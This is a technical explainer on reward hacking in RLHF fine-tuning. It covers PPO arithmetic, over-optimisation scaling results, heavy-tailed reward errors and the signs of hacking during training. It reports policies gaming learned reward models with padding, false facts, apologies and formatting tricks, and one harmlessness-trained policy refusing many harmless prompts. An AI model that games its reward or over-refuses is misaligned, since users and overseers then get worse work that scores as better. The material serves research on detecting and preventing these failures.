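# Reward hacking in RLHF fine-tuning and the regularisation of reward distributions

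## Background: how RLHF trains a language model with PPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any answer a single score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the language model so that its answers score higher. The method became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and said it had trained the model using RLHF.

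The score is only a proxy for what people want, so a language model can raise it while its answers get worse, which is called reward hacking. One family of remedies keeps the human data unchanged and regularises the distribution of the scores by controlling how large they get, how widely they spread and where zero lies. These remedies act at particular points in training, which are easiest to find by following one prompt from start to finish.

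### From example answers to a reward model

A model pretrained on web text has learned to continue text, so it may follow the prompt "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?" with another question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a model that continues "What is the capital of France?" by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers therefore first train the model on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Reinforcement learning starts from the resulting SFT model.

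The SFT model now writes two answers to the question about leaves, and a person marks the better one. The prompt is $x$, the preferred answer is $y_w$ and the other answer is $y_l$. Developers need many such pairs. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, used 33,000 prompts at this stage by Lambert's count. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) used 160,000 pairs to train its English reward model.

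The reward model was a language model with its last layer replaced. The original layer turned the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the replacement was a linear layer with a single output. The score $r(x,y)$ is that output at the last token of the answer, the first point at which the network has processed the whole answer.

Nobody tells the reward model what the right score is, since the data hold only comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired contests, fills the gap. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that an answer wins in proportion to its share of the two strengths. With strength written as $e^{r}$, and with $r_w$ and $r_l$ short for $r(x,y_w)$ and $r(x,y_l)$, the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ becomes

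$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}}=\sigma(r_w-r_l),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. It turns any number, however large or small, into a probability between 0 and 1. A score gap of 0 gives 0.50, a coin toss. A gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training makes the observed choices as probable as it can by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

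At a gap of 1 the loss is 0.31, and at a gap of 3 it is 0.05. If the reward model scores the rejected response higher by 1, the loss is 1.31, so training acts mainly on pairs in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the gap, so the comparisons do not determine any constant added to the scores of all responses to one prompt (the prompt offset).

A reward model's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs is an obvious but weak test of its quality. Zheng and colleagues found that their reward model had nearly reached its final accuracy after 200 of 1,000 training steps, but reinforcement learning that started from the 200-step version went poorly.

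### One PPO step in numbers

The reinforcement learning stage holds four networks in memory. The policy is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible response. The reference model is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The reward model scores responses, and the critic predicts the reward still to come. Zheng and colleagues started the policy from the SFT model and the critic from the reward model, so the quality of the reward model affected both the scores and the critic's starting point.

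Suppose the policy answers the question about leaves with "Chlorophyll breaks down", and treat this as three tokens to keep the arithmetic short. The reward model gives the complete response a score of 2.0, and that score arrives at the last token. (Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, and some hit the length limit before they end. A truncated answer looks unlike anything in the comparison data, so its score can be erratic. The usual fix, Lambert reports, is to score only finished responses and give the others a fixed penalty.)

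**The KL penalty.** Before anything else happens, the algorithm makes a deduction at every token for distance from the reference model:

$$r_t=-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\;+\;\begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{at the last token}\\ 0 & \text{elsewhere.}\end{cases}$$

Here $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens before $a_t$, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the probabilities under the policy and the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The summed logarithm, averaged over the policy's own responses, equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Zheng and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from settling too early on a single style of answer and to keep responses close to the kind of text the reward model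 was trained to score.

In the example, "down" had a probability of 0.50 under the policy and about 0.30 under the reference model. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 0.5, so with $\beta=0.1$ the deduction is 0.05 and the reward at the last token falls from 2.0 to 1.95. The deduction for a single token can also be negative, as it is for "breaks", which has a slightly lower probability under the policy than under the reference model.

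**The critic and the advantage.** A reward of 1.95 means little until one knows what was to be expected. At each position the critic outputs $V(s_t)$, its prediction of the total reward from there to the end, with KL deductions included. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) compares these predictions with what happened:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat{A}_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

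The prediction error at one token, $\delta_t$, is the reward received plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ adds up these errors from that token onward, giving later ones less weight. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 1 in nearly all RLHF because the score applies to the response as a whole. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for $\lambda$.

| | "Chlorophyll" | "breaks" | "down" |
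|---|---|---|---|
| Log of policy probability over reference probability | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| Reward after the KL deduction, $r_t$ | −0.02 | 0.01 | 1.95 |
| Critic's prediction before the token, $V(s_t)$ | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Surprise, $\delta_t$ | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.95 |
| Advantage, $\hat{A}_t$ (with $\lambda=0.95$) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.95 |

In the middle column, the critic's prediction fell from 1.40 to 1.00 after "breaks". Judged by that drop alone, the token was a mistake, and with $\lambda=0$ its advantage would be −0.39. But the response then scored better than the critic predicted, and with $\lambda=0.95$ this makes the advantage positive. The value of $\lambda$ therefore sets how much the advantage depends on the critic's predictions. A low value passes the critic's errors on to the policy, while a high value relies on the actual outcome, which is noisy because it depends on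 everything that came afterwards.

The critic also learns from the episode. At the first token it predicted a total reward of 1.20, but the actual total was 1.94. Training reduces the squared difference between these totals, so a similar answer to the same prompt will have a smaller advantage next time.

**The clipped update.** The sign of the advantage sets the direction of the change. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in that context, and a negative one makes it less likely. What remains is to decide how far to go, and this is the part that gave proximal policy optimisation (PPO) its name. The algorithm maximises

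$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ compares the current policy with the policy that wrote the response, which is not the comparison made in the KL penalty. At the first gradient step the two policies are the same, so $\rho_t$ is 1. If the probability of "down" rises from 0.50 to 0.65 after a few steps on this batch, the ratio becomes 1.3. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the two terms are $1.3\times0.95=1.24$ and $1.2\times0.95=1.14$, and the minimum is the second. Because that term is constant, this token now contributes zero gradient.

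For a negative advantage, the cut-off is instead at a ratio of 0.8. Taking the minimum also keeps the gradient from becoming zero when the policy has moved in the wrong direction. For example, if a token with an advantage of −0.5 has become more likely, with a ratio of 1.3, the unclipped term is −0.65 and the clipped term is −0.60. The minimum is the unclipped term, so the update pushes the token's probability back down.

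Clipping limits each update but not the whole run, because the next batch comes from the new policy and the ratio starts again at 1. The probability of "down" could go from 0.50 to 0.60, then to 0.72, then to 0.86, with every step inside the limit. Only the KL penalty is measured from the starting point, and here it would have grown from 0.05 to about 0.10, against a score of 2.0. In many runs clipping has no effect. Lambert observes that developers often take a single gradient step per batch, in which case the ratio never leaves 1. The open Tülu 3 recipe used four passes over each batch for its models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only one for its 405-billion model, to keep training stable.

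### Reward hacking, instability and forgetting

The update above depends on the score of 2.0, which can be wrong. Zheng and colleagues describe a user who asks for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi dish. The human annotator preferred a reply that asked for more details. The reward model gave a higher score to a reply that looked more helpful but contained false information about the dish. One such error does little harm, but PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely whatever the reason for the score. Over thousands of batches, it will reinforce responses that score highly for reasons unrelated to quality.

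Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward (the reward model's score) rises while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls. Many papers call this reward model over-optimisation. Two other failures that can spoil an RLHF run are easy to confuse with reward hacking.

Ordinary training instability comes from the optimiser. An update that is too large can wreck the policy in one go, and the proxy reward then usually drops along with the quality. Smaller steps and clipping address this. During reward hacking the optimiser may be working perfectly well. In the plain PPO runs of Zheng and colleagues, on a model of 7 billion parameters, the training loss converged smoothly and the rewards went up, while human and GPT-4 judges saw no matching improvement. (They discuss this under the heading of instability and "pattern collapse", so the vocabulary in the literature is looser than the distinction.)

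Forgetting is the loss of skills the policy already had. A model may give answers to the training prompts that humans also judge to be better, yet get worse at tasks the reward model never scores, such as recalling facts from pretraining. One countermeasure, which InstructGPT used, is to add a term to the PPO objective that continues training the policy on ordinary pretraining text. This does not correct a reward model that gives bad answers high scores.

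The three problems can occur together. For example, a single oversized step may make the policy produce text for which the reward model's scores are meaningless. But the problems need different remedies, and steadier training curves are not evidence that a method reduces reward hacking.

### PPO and learned rewards in 2025 and 2026

PPO is now used alongside methods that have no critic. The best known is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm computes each response's advantage by comparing its reward with those of the rest of the group. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective and, in its standard form, moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss. A critic is typically as large as the policy, so dropping it roughly halves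 the memory and compute needed for training, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026).

Papers from 2026 disagree about how widely PPO is still used. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, write that PPO-style methods "have fallen out of favor" because an accurate critic is hard and expensive to train. Critics were also hard to train in their own tests, where errors were about the same size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and results varied sharply with the random seed. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, describe PPO as widely used for training models to reason. Much of the disagreement comes from treating PPO's two parts as one: the clipped objective, which GRPO inherited, and the critic, which many developers have dropped. Research on the critic continues. Wang and colleagues redesigned it and raised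 mathematics scores over standard PPO by 7.0 and 8.4 points on two small Qwen3 models, and *Start Classifying* (2026) trains the critic as a classifier instead of fitting a single number.

The source of the reward has changed more than the algorithm. In mathematics and programming, a short program can check the answer or run the tests, and training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Reward hacking was part of the motive for this approach, according to *G3PO* (2026). According to DeepSeek's report on its R1 reasoning model, as recounted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company used no neural reward model for the first version, R1-Zero, because it had found that such a model may be open to reward hacking in large-scale training. Lambert notes that many developers also switch off the KL penalty when they use verifiable rewards.

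However, no program can check whether an explanation of autumn leaves is clear and useful. *What Broke & Why* (2026) assigns verifiable rewards to tasks that allow them and learned rewards to open-ended helpfulness. DeepSeek itself brought preference reward models back for the last stage of R1. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rule-based checks with trained reward models and generative ones, which are language models that write out a judgement. According to the report, the generative models are harder to exploit but noisier. The recipe in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) separates checkable tasks from uncheckable ones, and for the uncheckable tasks a generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference answer. DeepSeek went furthest with the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), dropping the conventional scalar reward model and having the policy network itself grade responses against written criteria,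 or rubrics.

A rubric is still a proxy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that judges using the rubric preferred the model after reinforcement learning, while judges without the rubric preferred the model before that training.

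## Why optimising a learned reward ends in exploiting it

### True reward plus error

A reward model's score for a response is the reward the response deserves plus whatever the reward model got wrong:

$$\hat r(x,y)=r^*(x,y)+e(x,y).$$

The proxy reward $\hat r$ is the sum of the true reward $r^*$ and an error $e$, and PPO receives only this sum. A response can score highly because it is good or because the error raises its score, and the top scorers in any batch tend to benefit from both.

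Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out how the credit divides in the simplest case, where true reward and error are independent and normally distributed. With both averaging zero,

$$\mathbb{E}[r^*\mid \hat r]=\hat r\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to the question about autumn leaves and a developer keeps the one with the highest score. If true reward and error both have variance 1, that answer scores about 2.5 on average, of which 1.25 is true reward and 1.25 is error. If the error variance is 0.25 instead, it scores about 1.97, of which 1.58 is true reward.

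Reinforcement learning makes the same selection gradually, and the KL penalty does not separate the two parts. The policy that maximises expected proxy reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r^*(x,y)/\beta}\;e^{\,e(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference model, but their reward errors differ by 1, then at $\beta=0.1$ the optimal policy makes the one with the higher learned reward $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times more likely. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) derives a similar extra factor and gives a small example in which RLHF lowers the share of acceptable answers, even though the reward looked predictive in training.

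However, independent normal errors cannot explain reward hacking. In the formula for $\mathbb{E}[r^*\mid\hat r]$, expected true reward always rises with proxy reward, though by less than the proxy scores suggest. Gao and colleagues pointed this out because true reward fell in their experiments, so the errors there had to behave differently.

### The policy moves to where the errors are large

The reward model learned from responses the SFT model wrote and is most accurate on similar ones. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. In the invented numbers below, true reward peaks at 200 words, but the training data contain only answers of 50 to 150 words, and the reward model has fitted a straight line to them.

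| Length in words | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −0.25 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 |
| Proxy reward | −0.17 | 0.83 | 1.83 | 2.83 | 4.83 | 6.83 |
| Error | 0.08 | −0.17 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 3.83 | 8.83 |

Within the training range the error is at most 0.17, and a test on held-out pairs would show little wrong. A policy that starts at around 100 words correctly gets positive advantages for its longer answers. The update makes long answers more likely, so the next batch is longer, and the longest answers in that batch again have the highest advantages. Beyond 200 words the true reward falls, but the proxy reward keeps rising at the same rate, so the scores give no sign that the policy should stop there. From that point on, the error grows by more than the proxy reward does.

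More comparisons of the same kind would not fix this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes the general argument. A reward model that cannot match human judgement everywhere has to compromise, and training on the SFT model's responses favours accuracy on those responses. Once the policy changes, different reward model parameters would generally fit its responses better. RLHF may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and unlimited reinforcement learning.

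They tested the diagnosis by changing only the reward model's fit to the current policy. They weighted each old comparison by the probability of its two responses under the current policy, divided by their probability under the SFT model. Periodically retraining the reward model with these weights, without new labels, gave better policies than standard PPO on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports a similar benefit from adapting the reward model to the policy's latest responses during PPO.

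### Gao and colleagues' measurement

Finding the point where the true reward starts to fall requires measuring it throughout training, and human labels are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then used PPO to train a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. The gold model scored the policy's responses, but these scores were not used in training.

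The gold reward rose, peaked and fell as the proxy reward went on climbing. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$ as the distance from the starting policy, one curve fitted the runs well:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

(This $\beta$ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, with a gold reward of $\beta d$. For example, if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the gold reward peaks at 1.79 at a KL divergence of 20, and returns to its starting value at a divergence of 148. With $\beta=0.3$, it peaks at 3.09 at a divergence of 106.

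Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ hardly changed with their size. Gao and colleagues interpret $\alpha$ as reflecting the loss from ordinary noise, and attribute $\beta$ mostly to the reward model failing outside its training data. On that reading, a bigger reward model helps because it extrapolates better. More data also helped, though less regularly, and below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the training than a smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

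They also tried best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of $n$ responses. The curve was $d(\alpha-\beta d)$. They chose this form using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still fit the data up to $n=60{,}000$. Best-of-$n$ peaked at a much smaller KL divergence than PPO did, so the same divergence can correspond to very different amounts of optimisation under different methods.

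All these PPO runs had the KL penalty switched off. In separate runs that varied its strength, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping the run early would. At any given distance, the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward but no measurably higher gold reward, so the gap between the two was wider. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. Lambert instead writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance.

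Stopping early can still help a great deal. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), PPO against an ordinary reward model reached a win rate of 40.2% with the KL penalty, at a KL divergence of 9.2, and 7.2% without it, at a divergence of 192.6. Because the divergences differ so much, the comparison does not show whether the penalty does anything that early stopping would not.

### What later experiments confirmed and revised

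Researchers have found the gold reward rising and then falling wherever they have looked, but the exact shape of the curve is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the logarithmic form to results from methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold reward. A simple quadratic in $d$ also fitted well, so the logarithmic form is a good description of the data but not an established law.

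Gao and colleagues also predicted the effect of collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model during the run. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, splitting the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold reward. A second round would then add $0.69\,\beta d$, a third another $0.41\,\beta d$ and a fourth another $0.29\,\beta d$. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of PPO with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million and proxies of 70 and 160 million. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, and for most variants the gains got smaller after the third, roughly as predicted. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best by a wide margin. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds in every variant, and policies that had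 over-optimised early often failed to recover unless training restarted from the SFT model.

The role of data, which Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly, is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gain from $M$ comparisons at a KL divergence of at most $K$ obeys

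$$\text{gain}\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. Each half of the minimum has a simple origin. A policy close to the reference model can only select so hard, which gives $K$. And $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, while the best of $N$ normal draws grows only like $\sqrt{2\log N}$. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, moving further cannot raise the bound and risks over-optimisation.

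Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 to 0.99, while growth proportional to $M$ gave an $R^2$ of roughly 0.5. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only a quarter, so on these figures, buying more labels reduces reward hacking slowly. But they selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy rather than training one, so their result has not been tested in the feedback loop of an actual PPO run.

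In all of this work, the gold reward is the output of a model. Gao and colleagues note that their design does not cover a second gap, between what labellers choose and what people really want.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the limits of the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) argues that whether a KL penalty restrains reward hacking depends on how often the reference model already produces responses with enormous reward errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

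An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a>0$. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while power laws are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. This policy almost always behaves like the reference model but very occasionally produces a response with an extremely high score.

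To see the arithmetic, let the policy produce responses with an error above $t$ in a fraction $10/t$ of cases and otherwise copy the reference model. In the heavy-tailed case the reference model produces such an error with probability $t^{-3}$, and in the light-tailed case with probability $e^{-t}$. If the policy raises the probability of an event from $p$ to $q$ and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is

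$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

| Error threshold $t$ | Share of hacked responses | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.00 |

The average proxy reward rises by about 15 in every heavy-tailed row and by about 10 in every light-tailed row. The KL divergence needed for that gain stays near 10 with a light tail but falls towards zero with a heavy tail, because the hacked responses become rarer faster than the logarithm of their improbability grows. At a penalty strength of 0.1, the policy in the second row incurs a KL penalty of only 0.015 while gaining 15 in proxy reward. Its true reward has not improved, and if the true reward is light-tailed, it cannot improve noticeably while the policy stays this close to the reference model.

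The result reverses when error and true reward are independent and both light-tailed. If true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy reaches any level of it as the penalty weakens.

**Tails in real reward models.** Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in reward at a KL divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for that much divergence. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences,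 and light-tailed scores suggest that the reward model's error is light-tailed but don't prove it.

If errors are light-tailed, the fall in gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think that error and true reward are probably not independent, and they give an example of how this can limit true reward even when errors are light-tailed. Let true reward be normal with variance 1. Responses with true reward between −1 and 1 get a normal error with variance 4, and all others get no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. The highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so even the strictest selection cannot push the average true reward above 1. The growing errors in the length example break independence in a similar way, and they can also do harm without a heavy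 tail.

When proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, optimising them can make the gold reward collapse. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) created heavy tails by raising the size of each proxy reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on these rewards with GRPO and a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed. The transformation preserves the ranking of responses, so the collapse must have come from the numerical size of the scores.

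Replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare responses more heavily, mostly prevented the collapse. In the second row of the table above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5 and the KL divergence is 0.15. In the third row, the Rényi divergence rises to 16 while the KL divergence shrinks. Zhang and colleagues stress that they built these heavy tails artificially, and that common open reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts. Theory does not yet cover the heavy-tailed case. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for KL-regularised learning from a wrong reward, but only with light-tailed noise.

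### What a defence can change

The simplest defence is to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, with a KL penalty or early stopping. This requires no knowledge of where the reward model's errors are, but it doesn't correct them either. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", since the policy still maximises the same faulty reward within a smaller space. KL divergence is also only a rough indicator of over-optimisation. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), keeping the policy to the kinds of response the reward model had seen avoided over-optimisation, even at larger KL divergences than those at which runs with a KL penalty failed.

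Another option is to limit the size of the reward. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward rules out the catastrophic case, because no single response can then receive an enormous score. They add that this can backfire where the true reward has heavy tails. A trading agent with clipped rewards, for example, would have no incentive to avoid a huge loss. A bound that preserves the order of the scores, such as a sigmoid, still scores the 400-word answer in the length example above the 200-word one, and only reduces how much the policy gains by preferring it.

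Correcting that order takes a better reward model, whether through new comparisons, reweighted old ones or caution about unfamiliar responses. The 2025 work on pessimistic reward models fine-tuned the reward model not to overrate unfamiliar responses. With that model, PPO without a KL penalty reached a win rate of 40.8% at a KL divergence of 114. The penalised run on the ordinary reward model reached 40.2% while staying within a KL divergence of 9.2.

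## What reward hacking looks like during training

In an ordinary training run, developers have no gold reward, but they can track the proxy reward, the training loss, the policy's token probabilities and the answers themselves. Zheng and colleagues wanted to know which of the available signals indicate a failing run, so that developers could monitor training without asking humans or GPT-4 to judge every checkpoint.

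### A failing run with smooth curves

Zheng and colleagues' test case was a plain PPO run that trained a Chinese chat model. The loss was smooth and the reward rose, but human and GPT-4 judges were not impressed when they compared the model's answers with those of the SFT model. The policy had settled on a few patterns of answer that earned abnormally high scores, a failure the researchers call pattern collapse.

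The smooth loss was no evidence against reward hacking, because PPO computes the policy and critic losses from proxy scores. Both losses can be smooth even when those scores are wrong.

Four other measurements did change as the judges' assessments and the reward model's scores diverged. The KL divergence rose, the answers got longer, their perplexity fell, and the distribution of scores grew a long upper tail. Zheng and colleagues report that such metrics can quickly reveal a serious deviation, but that telling apart two policies of similar quality remained hard.

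### How to read the four signals

The KL divergence can rise whether or not the policy's answers improve. A steep rise is a good reason to read some of the answers, but there is no fixed value at which true quality starts to fall. Zheng and colleagues used a KL penalty and improved their model's answers considerably at a divergence close to zero.

Large divergences can also be harmless. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) kept updating the reward model while they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. High divergence coincided with high reward at more training steps than in a run with a frozen reward model. The policy still had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark scored by a judge model (38.2%, against 30.2% for the frozen run).

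Part of any rise in KL divergence may come from longer responses, because a response's divergence is a sum over its tokens. At 0.02 per token, a 200-token response has a divergence of 4 and a 400-token response has a divergence of 8. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect.

Response length is the easiest signal to record, but it also rises in good runs. In the Llama experiments of Huang and colleagues, the better policy wrote answers 6% longer than the SFT model's, and the weaker one 15% longer. Zheng and colleagues noticed that length and perplexity changed similarly early in all their runs, including those that stayed stable, and suspected a bias in the reward model. An early rise is therefore weak evidence of how a run will end. A policy that exploits the reward model with a false fact or a compliment may not change the length of its answers at all.

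Perplexity measures how uncertain the policy is about its own text. For a response of $T$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}_\theta(y)=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)^{-1/T}.$$

If the policy gives each token a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, and if it gives each token 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25. Stock phrases lower perplexity because, after the first few words, the policy gives each remaining word a probability close to 1. However, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, so perplexity tends to fall in successful runs too.

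The reference model's perplexity on the same text adds useful information, and it costs almost nothing, since PPO already computes the reference probabilities for the KL penalty. The two perplexities and the KL divergence are linked:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=\log\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\mathrm{PPL}_\theta(y)}.$$

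The left side is the response's average contribution to the KL divergence per token. The invented numbers below show what the comparison can reveal.

| Text | Policy's perplexity | Reference model's perplexity | Log-ratio per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer at the start of training | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Template of familiar phrases | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.29 |
| Word salad | 1.5 | 60 | 3.69 |

Perplexity under the policy is equally low for the template and the word salad, because by then the policy has learned to produce either with high probability. The word salad has high perplexity only under the reference model. A fluent answer that is false or off topic has normal perplexity under both models.

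Zheng and colleagues scored answers to a fixed set of validation prompts at different stages of training. The distribution of scores kept its shape while the run was stable, then developed the long upper tail after the collapse. The mean can hide this change. If 100 answers all score 1 and 5 of them then jump to 9, the mean rises from 1.0 to 1.4, which looks like gradual progress. The median stays at 1, and the highest scores show that the gain came from only a few answers.

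The tail is a late warning, though. Zheng and colleagues think that prompts differ in how high their scores can go, so the best policy should come before the collapse. There may also be no tail if the policy adds the same trick to every answer, since all the scores then rise together. (The heavy tails in *Catastrophic Goodhart* are a different matter, since they concern the reference model's responses.)

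### What the answers look like

The most common form of reward hacking in practice is verbosity, according to *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which cites *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), a study of length in RLHF, among other papers. The policy writes longer answers that seem more detailed or better formatted, but their quality does not improve. *ODIN* attributes this largely to human raters, who tend to prefer longer responses.

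A reward model showed the same preference on one of Zheng and colleagues' test pairs. The prompt asks who Zou Kai is. The better answer briefly and correctly describes him as a Chinese gymnast, born in Sichuan in 1988, who won world and Olympic titles. The other answer is longer, gives the wrong year and province of birth, and says he competed at the 2000 Sydney Olympics, when he was 12. The reward model gave the longer answer a much higher score.

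Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *IR³* that a policy with a length bias padded its responses with wordy elaboration, repeated points, needless caveats and list-like filler. A policy trained to be harmless instead produced stock refusals, hedging and phrases about safety. After plain PPO, it refused 23.4% of clearly harmless prompts.

Some of the habits that policies learn are very specific. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, which led the policy to keep apologising until the training run collapsed. They also list markdown formatting, emojis and particular word sequences as patterns that policies exploit.

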